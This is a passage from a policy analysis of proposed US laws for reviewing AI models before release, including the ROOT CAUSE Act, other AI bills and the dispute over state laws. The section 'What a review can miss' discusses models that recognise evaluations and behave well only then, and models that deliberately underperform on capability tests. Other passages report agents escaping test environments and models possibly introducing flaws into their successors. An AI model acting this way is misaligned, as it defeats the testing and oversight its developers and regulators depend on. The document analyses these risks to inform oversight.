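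The time limit matters as much as the choice of agency. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model. A 30-day limit is much more realistic, but only if the agency has enough staff. If developers submitted 24 models a year at random times and each review took 30 days, an average of about two reviews would be under way at once. The Poisson distribution, also used in the outage calculation, gives about a 5 percent chance of five or more at any moment. An agency with four teams would usually keep up, though developers rushing to match a rival's release could overwhelm it.

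The law also has to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. Officials could let a dangerous model through by falling behind if the developer may then release it, but if the developer has to keep waiting, a shortage of testers would amount to a ban. A sensible compromise would allow the agency one extension of perhaps 30 days if it gives a written reason. After that, it would need a court order to hold the model longer.

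Instead of banning a model that fails, the agency could clear it for hospitals and software makers but not for the public, require stronger safeguards, or hold it back until defenders had fixed the flaws the model found. The developer should be able to appeal to a judge who can see classified evidence, since a company can't contest a test result it isn't allowed to see.

The government has already restricted models without a review law. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Congress created those powers to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether an American hospital should have a model. A review with a deadline, a standard and an appeal would be fairer to developers than improvised restrictions.

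### What a review can miss

Some models recognize that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, including when it has a chance to do otherwise. The model's suspicion makes good behavior in the test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, although the figure doesn't mean that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

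A made-up case shows how much weaker. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2 percent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, only about 40 of 1,000 test runs can reveal the problem. The chance that all 40 come out clean is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

The dangerous model would pass 1,000 test runs without a violation nearly half the time, because it behaves safely when it suspects a test. If it never suspected one, it would almost certainly commit a violation in that many runs. With the suspicion, testers would need about 3,700 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, and even that many wouldn't help if the model suspected every test.

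Tests of a model's ability are less vulnerable than tests of its behavior to the model guessing that it is being tested. A model that can't hack a network still can't if it guesses that the network is fake. A more capable model could deliberately do badly, but testers can look for that by training it further on the task and seeing whether its score jumps suspiciously. The government can therefore learn more from a review about what a model can do than about what it will do. To judge what it will do, officials also need records of how it behaves once people are using it.

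After release, developers also retrain models, connect them to new tools and let them work longer on each problem, and any of these changes can make a harmless model dangerous. Attackers improve too, as the hijacking tests by CAISI's predecessor showed. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) objected to relying on "a single point of intervention, in a lab environment." That criticism of testing alone is right, and it is a reason to add later checks while keeping the early one. A law could require a new review after substantial retraining and a short notice for smaller changes.

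Checks after release help least with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The review before release is the last chance to prevent misuse, so testers should judge these models as if they had no safeguards.

The largest gap in a review before release is that it would miss models that never reach the public. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during tests, and a review that begins when a developer prepares a release could easily come too late to prevent such a break-in. Companies also use models internally. As Salvaggio notes, Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. A model with that role can introduce flaws into its successors or gain access to the company's most sensitive systems even if no outside customer ever uses it.

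Congress could start the review earlier, when a developer first gives a model access to the internet or to its own research systems. This would cover the risk better, but the company would have to wait before using its own model. It would also be harder to enforce, because internal trials, unlike releases, aren't public.

### Other proposals for controlling powerful models

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to what Gottheimer wants. It would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But it counts a model as advanced only if its training used more than $10^{26}$ operations, so by Kaplan's account it would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Hawley calls the bill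 "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

The other proposals cover different stages in a model's life or call for examining the company instead of the model. In the table, "not reported" means the published accounts mention no such power.

| Proposal | What it would do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Test models in an Energy Department program | Bars deployment by developers that don't take part |
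| RSI Safety Act | Give the government answers on AI that improves AI | Not reported |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Require audits and transparency reports | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Make companies publish and enforce safety frameworks | Civil penalties, no blocking power reported |
| Senate draft | Impose a duty of care on AI companies | Could block unsafe models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers able to halt their models | Slowdown or shutdown orders |
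| Amodei's plan | Require risk assessments and outside testing | Could block risky training |
| European AI Act, in force | Evaluate models and fine their providers | Can restrict access to the market |

Gottheimer's recent bill, the RSI Safety Act, appears from its announcement to be about disclosure. He introduced it with Moran on 24 November to give the government "needed answers" on recursive self-improvement, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. A review before release leaves a gap around companies' internal use of AI, which the bill could partly fill. Unless its text goes well beyond the announcement, the bill does not create the mandatory review he called for.

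There are several similar proposals. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have NIST track how far AI is building its successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies report AI's role in developing new models. All of these proposals need a workable definition of AI self-improvement that excludes uses unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion, such as correcting a typo in training code. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jackson) tries to separate such routine work from cases that call for stronger safeguards.

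The FRONTIER AI Act relies on outside audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Auditors can examine internal controls that a test of one model would never reach, such as who can turn off an alarm. But as in accounting, a company that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer a lenient one. The bill grew out of a June draft that a safety group thought did too little about "dangers of advanced AI," as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. After the Hugging Face breach, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). That language would cover developers' own tests, which a release review could miss.

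Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act outline in November. Johnson reports that it would also make companies disclose how they use AI for autonomous research. So far, California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws around public safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

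The Senate draft would be much tougher, although it would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted both a legal duty of care and a power to block releases. A duty of care mostly works through lawsuits after someone has been harmed. To block a model before release, the government would need evidence from something like Gottheimer's review.

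The AI Kill Switch Act would apply later still. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a developer to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This power would complement a review because it could address dangers that appear only after release. But the secretary would have to act quickly on a model the government might never have examined. Records from an earlier review would make a mistaken order less likely.

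Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most ambitious plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Besides outside testing, it would place evaluators inside the companies and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It deals with internal models more directly than the other proposals do, because the wait applies whether or not the company releases anything. Amodei opposes a general pause. Gottheimer's call covers a narrower problem but would be much easier to write into law.

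The European Commission already has powers that American officials lack. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). But European law doesn't make developers wait for approval, so the Commission can still learn about a dangerous model at the same time as everyone else.

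The EU's first big cases may show whether such a law covers testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents escaped from test environments. Some lawyers think a research exemption protects that testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Congress could avoid the same argument by stating that its law covers any model connected to outside systems, even if the developer calls the work research.

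### Objections to mandatory review

Delay is the most practical objection. Johnson reported that at a House hearing on 2 December, Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed. This is a strong argument against writing detailed technical rules into a statute, but a weaker one against a law that sets the deadline, the agency's powers and the right to appeal, and lets testers update the tests every month.

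Burlison also wanted to know where existing laws fall short before adding new ones. At the same hearing, Chilson suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue deceptive AI products. The agency could punish a company for lying about a model's safety, but only after the model was in use, and a company can release a dangerous model without lying about it.

Delay can also do harm. If a new model finds flaws better than the old one, defenders go without it while it is in review. Early access for trusted partners, which the June order already provides for, mostly solves this problem. But small organizations are less likely to be on the partner list, so the agency should include organizations that protect them, such as the security firms that serve rural hospitals.

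Trump raised competition with China before canceling the May signing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Gottheimer answered in June that the country could beat China while protecting itself. How much the two goals conflict depends on what the law delays. A 30-day review of a release would cost a company some sales, but its researchers could keep working on the next model. A review before internal use, or Amodei's wait of up to 90 days, would slow research. If the American lead were six months, a three-month delay would be half of it, so people worried about China have much better reason to oppose those versions than to oppose Gottheimer's.

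A mandatory review would also miss some foreign models. Congress could make a Chinese company submit a model before selling it in the United States, but not before posting the weights on a server abroad. American developers would then face a burden that some of their competitors avoided. This disadvantage is a reason to keep the review short and seek an international agreement on testing, but it doesn't make unexamined American models any safer.

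David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares in November, Salvaggio reported, and a company that size can hire 50 people to handle a review that would overwhelm a startup. But Amodei's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong, and who benefits depends on the details. A review that covers only models with dangerous abilities, charges no fee and has a firm deadline would fall mainly on the leading companies, while a license that every developer needed would protect them.

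Capture can also happen slowly, inside the agency. Testers who depend on a company's engineers to explain its model may come to see problems as the company does, and some will hope to work there. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help outsiders notice if one developer's models always passed. The agency could do that without revealing the test questions, which must stay secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

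The shortage of government experts is a harder problem, because finding qualified reviewers takes time, even after a law requires the reviews. The four teams in the earlier example might need ten testers each, and AI companies would compete to hire all 40. Congress has begun to address this. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) said in June that she had advanced measures to improve the government's capacity to test frontier models. Until the agency has enough staff of its own, it could hire outside evaluators such as METR, as long as the government, not the developer, pays them and sets the terms.

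## What the bill needs to become law

The ROOT CAUSE Act has to pass the House and Senate in identical form before the 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. On 5 December they had 29 days left, including the holidays. The act is very unlikely to pass on its own in that time. Its supporters could try to attach it to a larger bill, but its realistic chance of passing probably comes in 2027.

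### The remaining steps

A House bill goes first to the committees that handle its subject. Those committees aren't named in news coverage of the act, but the subject of each November proposal suggests where it would go.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Board within CISA, CISA's work with providers | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
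| AI agents in federal agencies | Oversight | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Standards or model tests at NIST | Science, possibly also Energy and Commerce | Commerce |

A bill that only creates a board would move faster than one that also covers agents, because it would go through fewer committees and so give fewer chairs the chance to delay it. The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee has already held a hearing on AI security, according to Tech Policy Press.

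The committee would normally hold a hearing, amend the bill and vote on it. House leaders could then use a fast procedure for widely supported bills, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects, but a single objection can force days of procedural votes, and ending debate takes 60 votes. Sen. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, objected in 2025 to a quick renewal of the law on sharing cyber threat information. He could also object to quick passage of this bill.

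The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law only if Congress is still in session. The bill would therefore have to reach President Trump by about 22 December to become law without his signature. He could still sign it if it arrived later.

Skipping the committee stage would save time but could leave drafting mistakes in the bill. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before January. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), that act counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days before Lieu introduced the act. The breach prompted the act but began in an internal test, so the act might not cover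 it.

### Attaching the board to a larger bill

Congress often passes cyber measures as part of larger bills that it can't easily abandon. It created the post of national cyber director in the defense authorization act for 2021 and the duty to report cyber incidents within 72 hours in a 2022 spending law. The annual defense authorization, which sets military policy and spending limits, is an obvious candidate to carry this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades.

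This year's bill has had an unusually difficult passage. The House approved it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that Senate Republican leaders said they didn't have the votes to pass. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own.

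The House vote came almost four months before Luttrell and Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, so the bill's supporters would need to win a Senate amendment or persuade the negotiators who write the final compromise to add the board. Negotiators usually want the leaders of the relevant committees to agree before adding outside material, so Paul's view could matter here too.

The threat-sharing law has a stronger claim on the negotiators' attention. Congress has extended its legal protections past September, but only until 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the defense bill to extend those protections through 2035. If Congress renews the law in a separate bill, the board's sponsors could try to add their measure to that bill. But industries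 facing the December deadline would have good reason to oppose any addition that might delay the renewal.

Trump has also said he won't sign other legislation until Congress sends him the SAVE America Act, but the stopgap protecting the sharing of cyber threat information appears to have taken effect after he said this.

### The record of AI bills in 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The House passed a bill that week on what data centers pay for electricity, but it concerns electricity costs more than AI systems. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described an electricity measure as the only AI-related action Congress could plausibly take before the midterms, and called it "relatively toothless."

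The Senate was no further along. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three Senate proposals in mid-September: Kennedy's shutdown bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Hawley's safety bill. None had a timetable for a vote.

There is no published December count to compare with September's, but the best-known House bills had made little progress by late November. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee four months after its introduction. Trahan was rethinking how the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with Obernolte in July, would treat state laws. The SAFE AI Act existed only as an outline, and Beyer was still asking experts for advice on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

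Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks selected AI bills, listed only one enacted law as of January: the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated fakes. The Senate passed an earlier version in December 2024, but the House didn't act before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and Trump signed it on 19 May. This is mildly encouraging for the review board, because it shows that a bill that fails at the end of one Congress can become law within the first five months of the next. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act had the first lady's public support and only two votes against it in the House, and the review board bill has had no comparable support.

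The closest precedent is less encouraging. DHS proposed in 2023 to put the CSRB into law, and Congress never did.

### The September appeal and the December hearing

On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders asking them to act on AI immediately. They called the summer's hacks "warning shots," according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Trahan and Beyer led the group, which included Obernolte, Lieu, Jacobs and Foushee.

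The letter said that committees had already approved "dozens" of bipartisan bills, far more than the 11 Saxena counted. The signers may have included bills from before the summer or defined AI bills more broadly. By either count, the main obstacle came after committee approval, because House leaders decide which approved bills get a vote. The letter doesn't endorse the ROOT CAUSE Act, which came two months later, and neither of the act's sponsors signed it.

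The parties sounded further apart at the House Oversight Committee's hearing on 2 December. Johnson reported that Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies. Rep. Maxwell Frost of Florida said that companies building models capable of such breaches must also secure the systems they operate. Republicans and industry groups answered that regulators weren't making enough use of existing laws. Burlison cited the federal hacking law and laws against fraud and theft as examples.

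A review board could appeal to both parties. Its findings could support the rules that Democrats want, but they could also show that an agency already had the power to prevent an incident and failed to use it. The board would not itself regulate how companies build models. But it would be a new federal body with a budget, and some Republicans may prefer to give more work to existing agencies.

### Positions on this bill

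Coverage published by early December includes no comment on the ROOT CAUSE Act itself from the White House, the large technology companies, security firms or AI safety groups. This is weak evidence of what they think, because the bill was less than three weeks old and other AI bills were getting more attention.

Earlier positions suggest how the administration and industry might respond to the bill. The Trump administration emptied the CSRB and prefers voluntary arrangements with AI companies, so it would probably resist a board with subpoena power more than one without it. The large technology companies' trade group told the Senate in 2024 that a board could be useful but opposed giving it subpoena power. Security firms have endorsed Gottheimer's bill on AI agents, which could create demand for their products, but a review board offers them no such obvious benefit.

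The safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation has asked for more than a board. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer, its vice president of policy, asked Congress to require tests before release, reports of serious incidents and access for independent evaluators. A board could use those reports and evaluations but couldn't replace the requirements.

### What changes in January

Democrats won the House in the midterms and take over in January. They will chair its committees and decide which bills get hearings and votes. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, so he will be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda.

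The change will let the Democrats who promised investigations issue subpoenas through their committees, and their findings could strengthen the case for a permanent investigator. The committee investigations could also make a board seem less urgent, although a committee controlled by one party can't be as independent as a board.

The act will need a new Republican partner, because Luttrell announced in 2025 that he would not run for another term. A Republican partner matters even with a Democratic majority, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Garbarino is one Republican the sponsors could approach. He asked DHS to fix the CSRB's structure before filling its seats, and later became chair of House Homeland Security in July 2025.

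A new majority will also have bigger AI bills to consider. Lieu is drafting one on testing, audits and disclosure. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also hopes for more attention to consumer protection. Democrats could include the board in a large AI bill, which would give it more powerful supporters but would also tie it to the argument over state laws.

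### The dispute over state laws

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. A federal "floor" sets minimum requirements that states can exceed, while a "ceiling" prevents states from going further. AI companies generally prefer one national rule to 50 different ones. Many state officials and safety groups fear that Congress will cancel state protections and put little in their place.

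The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a budget bill's ban on enforcing state AI laws. Republicans were promoting similar language that November, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois has since become the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, the consulting firm ML Strategies notes.

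Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal move since Trump's order. The group argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws. Lieu agrees that only Congress can override them, but would reject a federal ceiling. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the sides were still far apart when a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate debated preemption in early December.

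A draft bill from June shows how this dispute can delay a narrow cyber measure. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and renewed the threat-sharing law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Banks and utilities wanted the renewal, but the draft tied it to the unrelated dispute over state AI laws. The House Democratic commission led by Gottheimer, Lieu and Foushee did not support the draft, as Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported.

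The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, originally would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary under which states could keep laws that offer more protection, but the new bill text had not appeared by late November. The SAFE AI Act outline also proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed. Its Republican sponsor, Maloy, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, so the disagreement is not simply between the parties.

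The ROOT CAUSE Act does not obviously need to override state law, since a federal board can investigate a failure without stopping California from regulating the company involved. But a senator could demand a ban on state AI laws in return for not blocking the bill, or House leaders could hold back all AI bills until they agree on one package.

Adding a duty to report AI incidents would make the bill harder to pass, because companies that already report to states would ask Congress to replace the state rules. The sponsors could make passage easier by leaving reporting to a separate bill and stating that the act doesn't affect state law. But until the separate bill passed, the board would know less about incidents that companies keep quiet.

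### What the executive branch could do without a new law

The administration could carry out part of each proposal now.

| Proposal | Possible without a new law | Needs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Review board | Appoint new CSRB members and assign them cases | Subpoenas and a board that a president can't abolish |
| Safeguards for agents | Amend OMB's memoranda and issue CISA directives | Duties that a later administration can't withdraw |
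| CISA coordination | Agree on contacts, drills and warnings with providers | Lasting legal protection for companies, and more money |
| Review before release | Test models whose developers agree | A duty to submit models |

Some of this is under way. The June executive order told agencies to strengthen the government's cyber defenses and set up voluntary model reviews. Starks reported that the administration has also proposed its own pilot program on AI and cybersecurity, separate from the $100 million pilot in Gottheimer's bill.

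Cantwell and Rounds appealed directly to the executive branch on 17 November, the day Luttrell and Torres introduced their act. In a letter to Clayton, they asked for a national effort against cyber threats that use AI. They warned that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services, according to Greig and Smalley.

Restarting the CSRB would be the quickest way to get a review of the November outages. The first board took about nine months to seat its members after Biden's order, but DHS now has a charter and three earlier reviews to work from. The department could choose members who don't work for the companies they might investigate, which would address much of Garbarino's criticism. The new board would still depend on companies' cooperation, and DHS could dismiss its members as easily as it dismissed the last ones.
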